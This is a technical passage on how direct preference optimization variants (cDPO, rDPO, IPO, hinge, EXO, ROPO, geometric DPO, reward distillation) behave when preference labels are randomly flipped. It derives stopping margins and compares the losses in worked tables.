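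### What the error bound promises

Chowdhury and colleagues turn unbiasedness into a guarantee about the trained policy. They consider log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of d fixed features plus a normalizing term. After training on n noisy pairs, the policy's expected true reward falls short of the optimal policy's by at most an amount of order

[√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε))] · √(d/n).

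Here κ is larger when the reference policy's responses cover the feature space poorly, and γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the model can produce.

Flipped labels multiply the error bound by 1/(1 − 2ε). Since the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, matching the guarantee for plain DPO on clean data takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

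The bound assumes that true preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that each label flips independently with the same probability, which is below 1/2 and known to the trainer. It also assumes bounded features and parameters, which rules out the infinite margins that deterministic preferences would require. Both the reference policy's responses and the sampled pairs must vary along every feature direction; otherwise the bound gains a term that shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

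The guarantee is loose for language models. The slope γ falls exponentially as the largest possible margin grows, so the bound is weakest for the confident models that DPO tends to produce. Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the parameter error for neural networks, but that bound includes a term that more data doesn't remove. They don't prove that rDPO beats DPO on a dataset of a given size. When n is small, the variance rDPO adds could outweigh the bias it removes.

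In practice nobody knows the flip rate, and Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing it by cross-validation. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from "perfect examples", inputs whose true class is certain. The equivalent for preferences would be pairs where one response is indisputably better. For these pairs η = 1, so every wrong label is a flip rather than a close call, and the share of wrong labels is ε. The estimate applies to the rest of the data only if annotators make mistakes as often on hard pairs as on obvious ones. Even in their classification tests, Patrini and colleagues found that estimating the noise was the bottleneck.

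### Smoothing with a negative rate

Substituting L(−m) = L(m) + m into the rDPO loss gives

R_s(m) = L(m) − [s/(1 − 2s)]·m.

cDPO is DPO plus s times the margin, so rDPO is cDPO with the assumed rate replaced by −s/(1 − 2s). At s = 0.2 that rate is −1/3, and the soft target becomes 4/3. No probability can reach a target above 1, so on a pair with a single label the update never stops. Its weight never falls below s/(1 − 2s), and the loss goes to minus infinity as the margin grows.

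The margin also grows much faster than under DPO. The table adds rDPO to the earlier comparison for a freely moving margin on one label.

| Training time t | cDPO, s = 0.1 | DPO | rDPO, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.93 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.90 | 4.46 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 4.57 | 14.5 |

Under rDPO, the margin eventually grows in proportion to t instead of log t. If a pair's only label is flipped, the margin grows just as fast in the wrong direction. Opposing labels limit this growth, whether they are on the same pair or on pairs similar enough to share parameters with it.

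For a pair with q above 1/2, the average rDPO loss has a finite minimum only if s is below 1 − q, the share of opposing labels. The table shows what happens when the trainer guesses the wrong flip rate in the running example, where the true rate is 20%.

| Assumed rate s | cDPO optimum | Mixture and rDPO optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 |
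| 0.3 | 0.39 | none |

Assuming too low a rate corrects only part of the shrinkage. Assuming too high a rate makes the margin too large, and the optimum is infinite once s reaches 0.26. Past that point the rDPO loss falls without limit, while the mixture loss levels off and its gradient shrinks toward zero. When preferences are unanimous, the optimum is infinite even at the correct rate, because both losses recover the clean DPO optimum, which is already infinite, so correcting for flips does not fix this problem.

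It is therefore safer to guess low. Patrini and colleagues give similar advice for a different reason. Backward correction inverts the noise matrix, which is nearly singular when flips are frequent, so they suggest mixing the matrix with the identity before inverting it. For two classes, this amounts to lowering s.

Research on classifiers had already connected smoothing with loss correction. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, observed that smoothing has the same effect as adding symmetric noise to the labels. Smoothing adds a multiple of the loss averaged over all classes, while backward correction subtracts a multiple of it. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, called this subtraction "negative label smoothing" and proved that, under symmetric noise, both backward and forward correction are equivalent to it in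 the average loss. For two classes, their rate matches the one above.

Wei and colleagues also worked out how much smoothing to use when some smoothing would help even on clean labels. If s₀ is the best rate for clean data, the best rate for data with flip rate ε is

(s₀ − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Flipped labels already have a smoothing effect, so less smoothing needs to be added. If the best smoothing rate without flips is s₀ = 0.1, a flip rate of 5% lowers it to 0.056, and a flip rate of 20% lowers it to −0.17. On this account, a trainer who suspects more noise should smooth less, which is the opposite of how people usually use cDPO.

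The same study shows that the loss can fall far below zero when the correction is too strong. On a small two-class dataset with 10% of labels flipped, Wei and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.198 with the negative rate suited to 10% flips, close to the 0.180 of ordinary training on clean labels. The loss fell to −28 with the negative rate suited to 20% flips, and to about −62,000 with the one suited to 30%.

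The results for accuracy are less consistent. Lukasik and colleagues trained image classifiers after replacing 20% of the labels at random. On ImageNet, smoothing at its best setting raised accuracy from 70.9% to 71.6%, although in theory it should have made the noise worse. Forward correction reached 73.4%. They attribute the gain from smoothing to regularization, since smoothing shrinks the model's scores and so makes individual wrong labels harder to memorize. On CIFAR-10, another image dataset, Wei and colleagues found that at 20% noise, strong positive and strong negative smoothing both reached about 89%, compared with 85% without smoothing. At 60% noise, negative smoothing reached 77.4%, no smoothing 75.3%, and strong positive smoothing 73.2%.

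Their formula for the best rate was far off on some data. On a small dataset of DNA sequences with 30% flips, it would give a rate of 0.25, yet accuracy was highest at −4, the most negative rate they tried. Classification accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so a classifier can be very overconfident without losing accuracy. In DPO, the margin also determines how far the policy's probabilities move, so these results are weak evidence that overcorrection would be harmless there.

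The number of labels per example matters too. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) analyses networks that memorize their training labels. If an example's only label is wrong, a corrected loss leads the network to memorize the error, while a smoothed label leaves some probability on the alternative. When the labels are mostly correct, the corrected loss does better. Preference pairs have so few labels that a large network trained for many passes is closer to the single-label case than to the case of unlimited labels, where rDPO recovers the clean margin.

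A trainer can detect memorization by watching the loss. *SIGUA* (2018) reports that backward correction makes flexible networks overfit and their average loss go negative, and it proposes a version that keeps the loss from going below zero. An rDPO loss below zero is normal for a single pair, and at s = 0.2 it occurs at any margin above 0.97. But the clean DPO loss that rDPO estimates can't be negative, so an average well below zero over a large dataset means the model has memorized labels or s is too high.

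*Label Noise* (2023) applies a similar idea to forward correction. Noisy labels set a lower bound on the average loss a model can reach without fitting the noise, and the paper proposes keeping the training loss from falling below that bound. For the flip mixture at ε = s = 0.2, the bound is 0.50 if all true preferences are unanimous and higher if they aren't. A model that memorizes every label can reach 0.22.

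### Two losses under one name

Some papers print the cDPO formula and call it rDPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, γ-PO, with "rDPO", which it credits to Chowdhury and colleagues, but the loss it gives is (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m). This is cDPO, because it has a plus sign where rDPO has a minus and lacks rDPO's divisor. The paper's theorem relating γ-PO to rDPO is therefore about ordinary label smoothing. The benchmark results listed under rDPO could come from either loss, and only the training code would show which.

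*Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rDPO formula correctly. But when it extends the formula to a variant of DPO that scores segments of a response, it prints the same loss in both terms without swapping the responses. With flip rate γ, the expression [(1 − γ)L − γL]/(1 − 2γ) equals L, so the correction cancels out as printed.

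The earlier test for cDPO, which compares the loss on one batch with smoothing off and on, also shows whether code implements cDPO or rDPO. With an average margin of 1, setting s = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.10 under cDPO and lowers it by 0.125 under rDPO. A negative training loss also rules out cDPO.

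## How do IPO and other losses limit the margin?

Conservative DPO keeps the logistic loss and changes its target, while other methods limit the margin by replacing the loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats DPO and several of its relatives as one family. Each loss in the family is a function f(m) of the reward margin m, borrowed from binary classification. The function must slope downwards at m = 0, so that training starts by favouring the response labelled as preferred. Its slope at large margins determines whether the margin stops growing. The table applies this view to a wider set of losses, for a pair with one label.

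| Loss | f(m) | Stopping margin | Effect at large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, with τ = β | (m − 1/2)² | 0.5 | pulls back, harder the further the margin overshoots |
| cDPO | −(1 − s) log σ(m) − s log σ(−m) | log((1 − s)/s) | pulls back with a weight below s |
| Pairwise EXO | reverse KL divergence to the soft target | log((1 − s)/s) | pulls back with a weight that fades to zero |
| SLiC hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | none |
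| DPO | −log σ(m) | none | pushes on with a fading weight |
| ROPO | DPO loss plus a multiple of σ(−m) | none | pushes on with a fading weight |
| rDPO | DPO loss minus a multiple of m | none | pushes on with a weight that never fades out |

Tang and colleagues distinguish losses under which the margin keeps growing, though ever more slowly, from losses under which it stops growing or shrinks again. (They print the condition for stopping as f′ ≤ 0, but their argument needs f′ ≥ 0.) They also describe the whole family as convex, although one of their examples, the "Savage" loss σ(−m)², is not. Convexity matters when labels are wrong. The slope of a convex loss never decreases as m increases, so the loss pushes at least as hard on a pair that the model ranks against its label as on an untrained pair. Only a non-convex loss, such as EXO or ROPO, can push less hard on a pair whose label looks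 wrong.

Tang and colleagues expand f around zero and find that the smooth convex losses all resemble a squared loss near the start of training. The minimum of this approximation is at −f′(0)/f″(0), which for DPO is a margin of 2, or a gap of 20 at β = 0.1. DPO itself doesn't settle there, because its slope approaches zero but never reaches it at any finite margin. Because the losses are similar near zero, a short run may show little difference between one that limits the margin and one that doesn't. Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* also treats DPO, IPO and SLiC as one family, and analyses noisy labels after a finite number of training steps instead of at the optimum.

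### Where IPO's target comes from

Azar and colleagues showed that DPO's KL penalty fails when preferences are deterministic, and they traced the failure to the quantity being maximized. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Raising a preference from 98% to 99% increases the log-odds about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, and at 100% the log-odds are infinite. Identity preference optimization replaces the log-odds with the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1.

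Let P(y) be the chance that response y beats a response drawn from the distribution that produced the training data, and let τ be the strength of the KL penalty. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y)/τ), and the log-ratio gap between two responses is

g = (P(y₁) − P(y₂))/τ.

This can't exceed 1/τ, however one-sided the preferences.

P(y) is an average over many comparisons, while a dataset records single ones. Azar and colleagues prove that a squared loss can use the recorded outcome instead, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, without changing the optimal policy. The proof relies on drawing both responses independently from the same distribution. Each pair then counts twice, once in each order. In the labelled order the target for g is 1/τ. In the reverse order the target for −g is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

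½[(g − 1/τ)² + g²] = (g − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss

L_IPO = (g − 1/(2τ))².

IPO gives every labelled pair the same target gap, 1/(2τ). In the example of two equally likely responses with a unanimous preference, the preferred response ends up with probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. DPO would raise this probability to 1 at every β.

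With more responses, the gaps can't all meet the target. In the dataset where a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the other two, so the loss is lowest when the gaps between neighbours are two thirds of the target and the gap between a and c is four thirds. If the three responses start with equal probabilities, they end at 45%, 32% and 23% with τ = 1, and at 96%, 3.4% and 0.1% with τ = 0.1.

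### Random flips rescale the target

Suppose a share q of a pair's labels favour y₁, and write T for the target gap 1/(2τ). The average IPO loss is

q(g − T)² + (1 − q)(g + T)² = g² − 2(2q − 1)Tg + T²,

with its minimum at g = (2q − 1)T. Under random flips, 2q − 1 = (1 − 2ε)(2η − 1), so the optimum is

g = (1 − 2ε)(2η − 1)/(2τ).

Flipping a fraction ε of the preference labels multiplies IPO's optimal gap by 1 − 2ε, and the trainer never has to specify a flip rate. Liang and colleagues derive the same shift for a unanimous pair, from 1/(2τ) to 1/(2τ) − ε/τ, and conclude that IPO is not noise-tolerant. They are right in the strict sense, because the optimum moves, but it moves by the same proportion for every pair, unlike in DPO. With 20% of labels flipped, the DPO margin falls by 52% for a preference probability of 0.9 and by 41% for one of 0.6, while the IPO margin falls by 40% in both cases.

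The rescaling also holds when pairs share parameters. Apart from a constant, the average IPO loss on flipped labels equals the loss on clean labels with τ replaced by τ/(1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 20%, training with τ = 0.1 has the same optimum as training on clean labels with τ = 0.167, and lowering τ to 0.06 would recover the clean-label optimum for τ = 0.1. A trainer who tunes τ against trustworthy comparisons can make this correction without knowing ε. By the same algebra, conservative IPO with one smoothing rate for all pairs is equivalent to IPO with a larger τ.

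This applies to averages over many labels. If a pair has only one label and that label is flipped, its target is −T, so IPO pulls the pair towards the wrong ranking.

### Converting between IPO and cDPO

For a pair with one label, cDPO stops at a gap of log((1 − s)/s)/β and IPO at 1/(2τ). The two are equal when

τ = β / (2 log((1 − s)/s)).

The table gives the matching values at β = 0.1.

| s in cDPO | Gap at the stop | Matching τ in IPO |
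|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 29.4 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 22.0 | 0.023 |
| 0.2 | 13.9 | 0.036 |
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 0.059 |
| 0.378 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Setting τ equal to β gives a stopping margin of 0.5 and an implied preference probability of 0.62, which corresponds to very heavy smoothing. Users can easily do this by accident in TRL, because the same `beta` setting (default 0.1) serves as β for DPO and as τ for IPO, according to Hugging Face. A user who keeps the default and changes only the loss type from DPO to IPO moves from a loss with no stopping point to one that stops at a gap of 5.

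Papers also define β differently in the IPO loss. *Cal-DPO* (2024) gives the loss as (g − 1/(2β))², which is the original with β in place of τ. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives (m − 1/2)², which is β² times the original and has the same minimum. Tang and colleagues write (m − 1)², which doubles the target, so their β equals 2τ. An older edition of the TRL documentation described `beta` as the reciprocal of the gap, which taken literally also means a target of 1/β.

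The loss before the first update, when every gap is zero, shows which version of IPO a program uses. At β = 0.1, this loss is 25 for the version in *Cal-DPO*, 0.25 for the survey's and 1 for Tang and colleagues'. The difference in scale matters most when a trainer adds IPO to another loss.

### Where the equivalence ends

Two losses with the same stopping margin can still have different gradients on either side of it. The next table compares cDPO at s = 0.1 with an IPO loss that has the same stopping margin and is scaled to start with the same weight. A positive weight pushes the margin in the direction of the label.

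| Recorded margin | cDPO | Matched IPO |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.90 | 2.22 |
| −5 | 0.89 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.09 | −0.51 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −1.42 |

IPO corrects an overshoot much more strongly than cDPO does. If similar pairs push a margin up to 5, IPO pulls it back more than five times as hard. When pairs conflict directly, the two losses can still produce similar margins. In the dataset with three ranked responses, cDPO ends with margins of 1.63 between neighbours and 3.27 between a and c, while the matched IPO ends with 1.46 and 2.93.

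IPO's firmer pull is a drawback when labels are wrong. Under cDPO, the weight of a label that the model contradicts can't exceed 1 − s, but under IPO it grows in proportion to the distance from the target, without limit. If the model ranks a pair correctly by exactly the target margin, a flipped label on that pair has twice its starting weight. Flipped labels seldom get much more than that as long as IPO holds margins close to the target, but they do on pairs whose margins have run far past it.

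The two losses also have different optima when the labels are mixed. With 74% of labels favouring y₁, the cDPO optimum in this comparison is 0.81 and the IPO optimum is 1.05.

The conversion fails if the software averages log-probabilities over tokens. The formulas use the log-probability of a whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. Some implementations of IPO, including the one in past versions of TRL, divide this sum by the number of tokens, so the target applies to the average gap per token. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a target of 5 per token corresponds to a total gap of 1,000. When the total reaches 22, the weight has fallen by only about 2%, so the run behaves as if the loss didn't limit the gap. For these responses, matching cDPO at s = 0.1 and β = 0.1 would take a τ of about 4.6 instead of 0.023. When the two responses differ in length, no value of τ determines the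 total gap. Hugging Face's current description of the `ipo` option doesn't mention averaging, so users need to check the code.

### The hinge loss in SLiC

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) predates DPO and takes its loss from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a set margin. Its version for human feedback, SLiC-HF, uses the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, without a reference policy. *RePO* (2025), which develops a related loss, describes SLiC-HF as a margin on this difference plus a separate regularization term. Tang and colleagues leave that term out and apply the hinge to the reward margin, as max(0, 1 − m). *AMaPO* (2025) calls this a hinge variation of DPO, and TRL offers it as the `hinge` option. At β = 0.1, it stops widening the gap at 10, the same point as cDPO with s = 0.27.

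The weight on a pair is 1 when its margin is below the threshold and 0 when it is above. The loss on a pair never lowers its margin, so a margin that overshoots the threshold stays there unless training on other pairs changes it.

With many labels per pair, the constant weight amounts to a majority vote. Between −1 and 1, each label pushes the margin equally hard in its own direction, so the majority moves it to 1. Above 1, only the opposing labels still push, so the optimum is exactly 1 whenever q is strictly between 1/2 and 1. Random flips leave q on the same side of 1/2, so they don't move the optimum, and the trainer doesn't need to know the flip rate. However, the loss discards the strength of the preference, so a pair that judges split 51 to 49 gets the same margin as one they split 95 to 5.

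### EXO's fading pull

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, start from the fact that KL divergence is asymmetric. Minimizing the cDPO loss is the same as minimizing the divergence from the soft target to the model's preference probabilities, the "forward" direction. Their method, efficient exact optimization (EXO), uses the "reverse" direction, from the model to the target. For one pair the loss is

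σ(m) log[σ(m)/(1 − s)] + σ(−m) log[σ(−m)/s].

Pairwise EXO requires smoothing, which is optional in DPO, because the second term of its loss becomes infinite at s = 0. Hugging Face recommends s = 0.001, which gives a very loose limit: a stopping margin of 6.9, or a gap of 69 at β = 0.1.

Ji and colleagues changed the direction of the KL divergence because a policy that can't represent the ideal distribution has to compromise, not because of noise. They argue that minimizing the forward KL spreads the policy's probability over everything the ideal policy might produce, while minimizing the reverse KL concentrates it on the most likely responses, as RLHF does. They prove that EXO follows RLHF's direction of improvement only as the number of sampled responses per prompt goes to infinity, but the pairwise loss uses two.

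Differentiating the loss gives

dL/dm = σ(m)σ(−m)(m − m*), with m* = log((1 − s)/s).

The factor m − m* is the slope of a squared loss with its target at m*, so pairwise EXO is IPO with an extra factor that shrinks at large margins in either direction. On mixed labels the optimal margin is (2q − 1)m*, and random flips again multiply it by 1 − 2ε. The extra factor also makes EXO redescending, unlike DPO, which means that a label loses influence as the model's margin against it grows. EXO therefore does little to correct a pair that the model has ranked badly wrong, or to reduce a margin that is far above m*.

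### ROPO's saturating term

Liang and colleagues wanted a loss that discounts suspicious labels, so they chose the gradient weight first and integrated it to obtain the loss. In terms of the recorded margin, the weight is

w(m) = [4α/(1 + α)²] · σ(−m) · (1 + ασ(m)),

where α is at least 1 and the fraction scales the maximum to 1. Because the derivative of σ(−m) is −σ(m)σ(−m), the corresponding loss is

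[4α/(1 + α)²] · [−log σ(m) + ασ(−m)].

The DPO loss grows without limit as a label becomes less plausible, but the added term levels off at α. Robust preference optimization (ROPO) trains with the combined loss, drops the pairs with the highest losses, and generates new responses to their prompts.

The next table shows the weights at α = 14, the value in their main experiments, beside those of the other losses.

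| Recorded margin | DPO | Hinge | EXO, s = 0.001 | ROPO, α = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.025 |

The ROPO weight peaks near a margin of zero. At large negative margins, where the model's ranking is opposite to the label, it falls towards 0.25, whereas the EXO weight falls to zero. The ROPO weight is positive at every margin, so the loss never acts to reduce a pair's margin. At large positive margins, it is 3.7 times the DPO weight. Liang and colleagues call the added term a regularizer, but it widens the margin on correctly labelled pairs.

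The same tendency appears with mixed labels. On its own, the added term has an infinite optimum whenever q is above 1/2, and this makes it noise-tolerant. Liang and colleagues prove that the preference probability it implies is 0 or 1 with or without flipped labels. When the two terms are combined, the DPO term keeps the optimum finite. The table gives the optimal margins for a clear preference and a close call, each with clean labels and with 20% of labels flipped.

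| Loss | η = 0.9, clean | η = 0.9, flipped | η = 0.6, clean | η = 0.6, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| IPO, τ = β | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EXO, s = 0.001 | 5.53 | 3.32 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 4.79 | 3.32 | 2.04 | 1.48 |

Flipped labels reduce ROPO's margin by a smaller share than they reduce the margins of DPO, IPO or EXO, but ROPO's margins on flipped labels are still larger than DPO's on clean ones. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues keep the DPO part, which gives softer preference probabilities. They suggest these could help a model avoid discriminating against minorities.

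## Can each pair have its own soft target?

Conservative DPO normally gives a near-tie and a clear-cut preference the same target, 1 − s, and so the same stopping margin. But the loss also allows each pair to have its own soft target p̂, an estimate of the true preference probability for the response labelled as preferred. With p̂ in place of 1 − s in the cDPO formulas, the weight on the pair's update is p̂ − σ(m), and the margin stops at log(p̂/(1 − p̂)). Finding p̂ is the hard part, but if the estimate is accurate, this is the clean margin that DPO would learn from unlimited unflipped labels, even when the pair has only one label.

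### Where a target can come from

If several people have judged a pair, their votes can be used to estimate its soft target. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta et al., 2024) defines the soft label as the share of votes for the preferred response. With three voters, this share is either 2/3 or 1. A two-to-one split gives a stopping margin of 0.69, but a unanimous vote gives an infinite one, as in standard DPO. Adding one imaginary vote to each side lowers the two targets to 0.6 and 0.8, and the margins to 0.41 and 1.39.

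Furuta and colleagues suggest the target (1 − ε)v + ε(1 − v), where v is the share of votes, for voters who err at a known rate ε. If the votes already contain the errors, this formula applies them a second time, as cDPO does. Undoing the flips requires the inverse of the flip mixture, (v − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Most pairs have only one label, so trainers often use a language model as a judge. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get a probability from one. The trainer can ask the same question repeatedly and average the verdicts, ask for a numerical score, or read the probabilities of the tokens for each verdict. Furuta and colleagues used token probabilities from Google's PaLM 2-L. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because such judges tend to favour one position.

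In one paper, most soft labels for the original pairs in popular datasets fell between 0.95 and 1, which leaves little variation for a per-pair method to use. The paper therefore introduced new datasets with closer pairs. Small label errors near 1 also matter a lot in cDPO. If a judge assigns a label of 0.99 where the true preference is 0.9, the stopping margin rises from 2.20 to 4.60.

A reward model can also supply a pair's soft target, since the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between its two scores into a probability. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) recommends using either this probability or averaged votes in its own loss. If a pair has only a binary label, the method treats the label as ground truth, and its loss reduces to plain DPO.

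The model being trained also supplies a probability, σ(m), without extra computation. This probability is useless as a cDPO target by itself, because setting p̂ = σ(m) makes the weight p̂ − σ(m) zero, and the model learns nothing from the pair. Methods that use the model's margin therefore combine it with the recorded label.

### Ties in cDPO and conservative IPO

At p̂ = 0.5, the cDPO weight is 0.5 − σ(m). It is zero at the start of training, when every margin is zero. If updates from other pairs then raise this pair's margin to 2, the weight becomes −0.38 and pushes the margin back toward zero.

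Furuta and colleagues object that cDPO unnecessarily forces the likelihoods of two equally good responses to be balanced. More exactly, cDPO makes the responses' implied rewards equal, which returns the odds between them to their value under the reference policy. If the reference policy made one response 100 times as likely as the other, cDPO restores that ratio.

A soft target of 0.5 pulls the rewards of the two responses toward each other. Equal rewards are correct under the Bradley–Terry model if well-informed judges split evenly, but if the judge simply couldn't tell which response was better, the pull erases a difference the model may have learned correctly from other pairs.

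Conservative IPO applies the same idea to the squared loss. If p̂ replaces the share of labels for the preferred response, the earlier calculation for IPO on mixed labels gives a target log-ratio gap of (2p̂ − 1)/(2τ), or (2p̂ − 1)/(2β) in Furuta and colleagues' notation. Their printed formula compares this target with the reward margin instead of the log-ratio gap. Taken literally, with β = 0.1 and p̂ = 1, it sets a target log-ratio gap of 50, ten times IPO's own target.

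The IPO target also falls to zero for a tie, but it is much less sensitive to overconfident judges. Raising p̂ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the IPO target gap by 22.5% but more than doubles the cDPO margin.

### Geometric averaging

Furuta and colleagues wanted a loss that leaves ties alone. They replace the probability of the preferred response with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, π(y₁)^p̂ · π(y₂)^(1−p̂), and swap the exponents for the rejected one. They do the same for the reference policy and ignore the normalizing constants. If a and b are the log-ratios of the two responses to the reference policy, the new gap is

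[p̂a + (1 − p̂)b] − [(1 − p̂)a + p̂b] = (2p̂ − 1)(a − b).

The loss, geometric DPO, is therefore

−log σ((2p̂ − 1)m).

By the chain rule, the weight on the update is

(2p̂ − 1)[1 − σ((2p̂ − 1)m)].

This is zero at p̂ = 0.5, whatever the margin. For any p̂ above 0.5 it is positive at every finite margin, so geometric DPO has no finite optimum for the margin. In effect, it is plain DPO with a β of (2p̂ − 1)β for each pair, and a smaller β doesn't make DPO's optimum finite.

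The table compares the weights. The DPO row applies to every target, since DPO ignores p̂.

| Loss | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| cDPO, p̂ = 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.22 | −0.003 |
| cDPO, p̂ = 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| cDPO, p̂ = 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Geometric, p̂ = 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Geometric, p̂ = 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
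| Geometric, p̂ = 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

cDPO and geometric DPO start with identical weights and differ once the margin moves. On a near-tie that the model ranks firmly the other way, cDPO makes a large correction and geometric DPO makes hardly any. At a margin of 3, geometric DPO still pushes a pair with p̂ = 0.7 upwards, and harder than plain DPO would.

As a result, geometric DPO slows margin growth for weak preferences only for a while. If a margin m again starts at zero and moves freely, then after training time t it satisfies u + e^u = 1 + c²t, where c = 2p̂ − 1 and u = cm.

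| Target p̂ | t = 5 | t = 20 | t = 100 | Stopping margin in cDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain DPO) | 1.50 | 2.90 | 4.57 | none |
| 0.95 | 1.46 | 2.97 | 4.84 | 2.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 2.81 | 6.66 | 0.85 |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 4.43 | 0.20 |

By t = 100, the pair with a 70% preference has a larger margin than the pair with a 100% preference, so the method depends on stopping early. In their runs, Furuta and colleagues found that the reward gap grew less than under DPO, which fits the early columns. They also had to raise β, because the factor 2p̂ − 1 makes every update smaller. On a planning dataset, geometric DPO did best at β = 0.3 and plain DPO at β = 0.1. At β = 0.3, a pair with p̂ = 0.7 behaves like a DPO pair with β = 0.12.

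Geometric DPO beat cDPO in the geometric DPO paper's win-rate tests, and the paper attributes this to an "objective mismatch". cDPO matches the preference probabilities accurately, but if a model always outputs its most likely response, only that response needs to be good. The paper illustrates this with 100 possible actions whose reward rises linearly, and training data concentrated around two of them. The policy computed from the cDPO rewards peaked in a low-reward region where data were plentiful, while DPO and geometric DPO moved probability to high-reward actions.

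The example is weaker evidence against cDPO than it looks. Each policy in it is the data distribution times exp(r), which is the RLHF solution at β = 1, so accurate rewards will leave much of the probability where it started. A trainer who wants a larger shift can lower β without distorting the rewards.

### Regressing on a reward model

Reward-model distillation uses the reward model's scores directly, without converting them into probabilities. Fisch and colleagues train the policy with the loss

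[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − m]²,

so each pair's target margin is the difference between its two scores. The optimum for a single pair is the same as in cDPO with p̂ = σ(r₁ − r₂), but the gradients differ. If the scores differ by 8 and the margin has reached 4, the cDPO weight is only 0.018, because both values imply near-certainty. The squared loss still has a slope of 8 and keeps training towards the full difference.

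Distillation can train the policy on any number of pairs without preference labels. The reward model can be larger than the policy, and it needs to score the data only once, before training. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover all possible responses, the minimizer over all policies also solves the RLHF problem, for any β above zero. The proof assumes finite rewards but not the Bradley–Terry model. IPO with τ = β/2 is the special case in which the preferred response has a reward of 1 and the rejected one has a reward of 0, so every pair has a target margin of 1.

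The cap depends on the quality of the reward model. Finite scores keep the targets finite, but if the reward model has memorized a flipped label, the target will reflect that error. Fisch and colleagues therefore also use several reward models. For each batch, they take the smallest of the models' distillation losses and add a KL penalty that favours policies near the reference. In one experiment, they trained five reward models on subsets in which longer responses won between 20% and 80% of the time, so that the models differed in their bias towards length.

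### Targets that move during training

Other methods get a varying target from the training run itself. In *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024) look for the smoothing rate that brings the gradient from a single label closest to the gradient for the true preference. Without smoothing, the gradient is right on average but noisy. At s = 0.5, the gradient no longer depends on the label, which removes both the noise and the information the label carries.

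For squared error, the best rate minimizes

η(1 − s − η)² + (1 − η)(s − η)²,

which gives s = 2η(1 − η). That is 0.18 for a true preference of 0.9 and 0.48 for one of 0.6. Under a different measure, which counts how often the two gradients fail to match exactly, the best rate is the smaller of η and 1 − η. Both rules need η, and a trainer who knew η could simply use it as the target.

Their practical method, confidence-aware label smoothing, estimates a smoothing rate for each group of pairs rather than for each pair. It groups pairs by how far the model's implied probability is from 0.5. Within each group, it keeps a running estimate of the share of labels that contradict the model's ranking, and uses that share as s. A starting value with an adjustable weight steadies the early estimates. If labels contradict 5% of the model's most confident rankings and 40% of its least confident ones,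 the two groups get rates of 0.05 and 0.40.

With unlimited data, this method over-smooths. Huang and colleagues prove that the implied probability for a true preference η above 0.5 settles at 1 − 2η + 2η², or 0.82 for η = 0.9. Disagreement among the labels already lowers the target to 0.9, and the method then smooths by the same disagreement again. On repeated passes through a small dataset, the method may under-smooth instead, because the model's predictions rarely differ from labels it has memorized, so the estimated rate falls.

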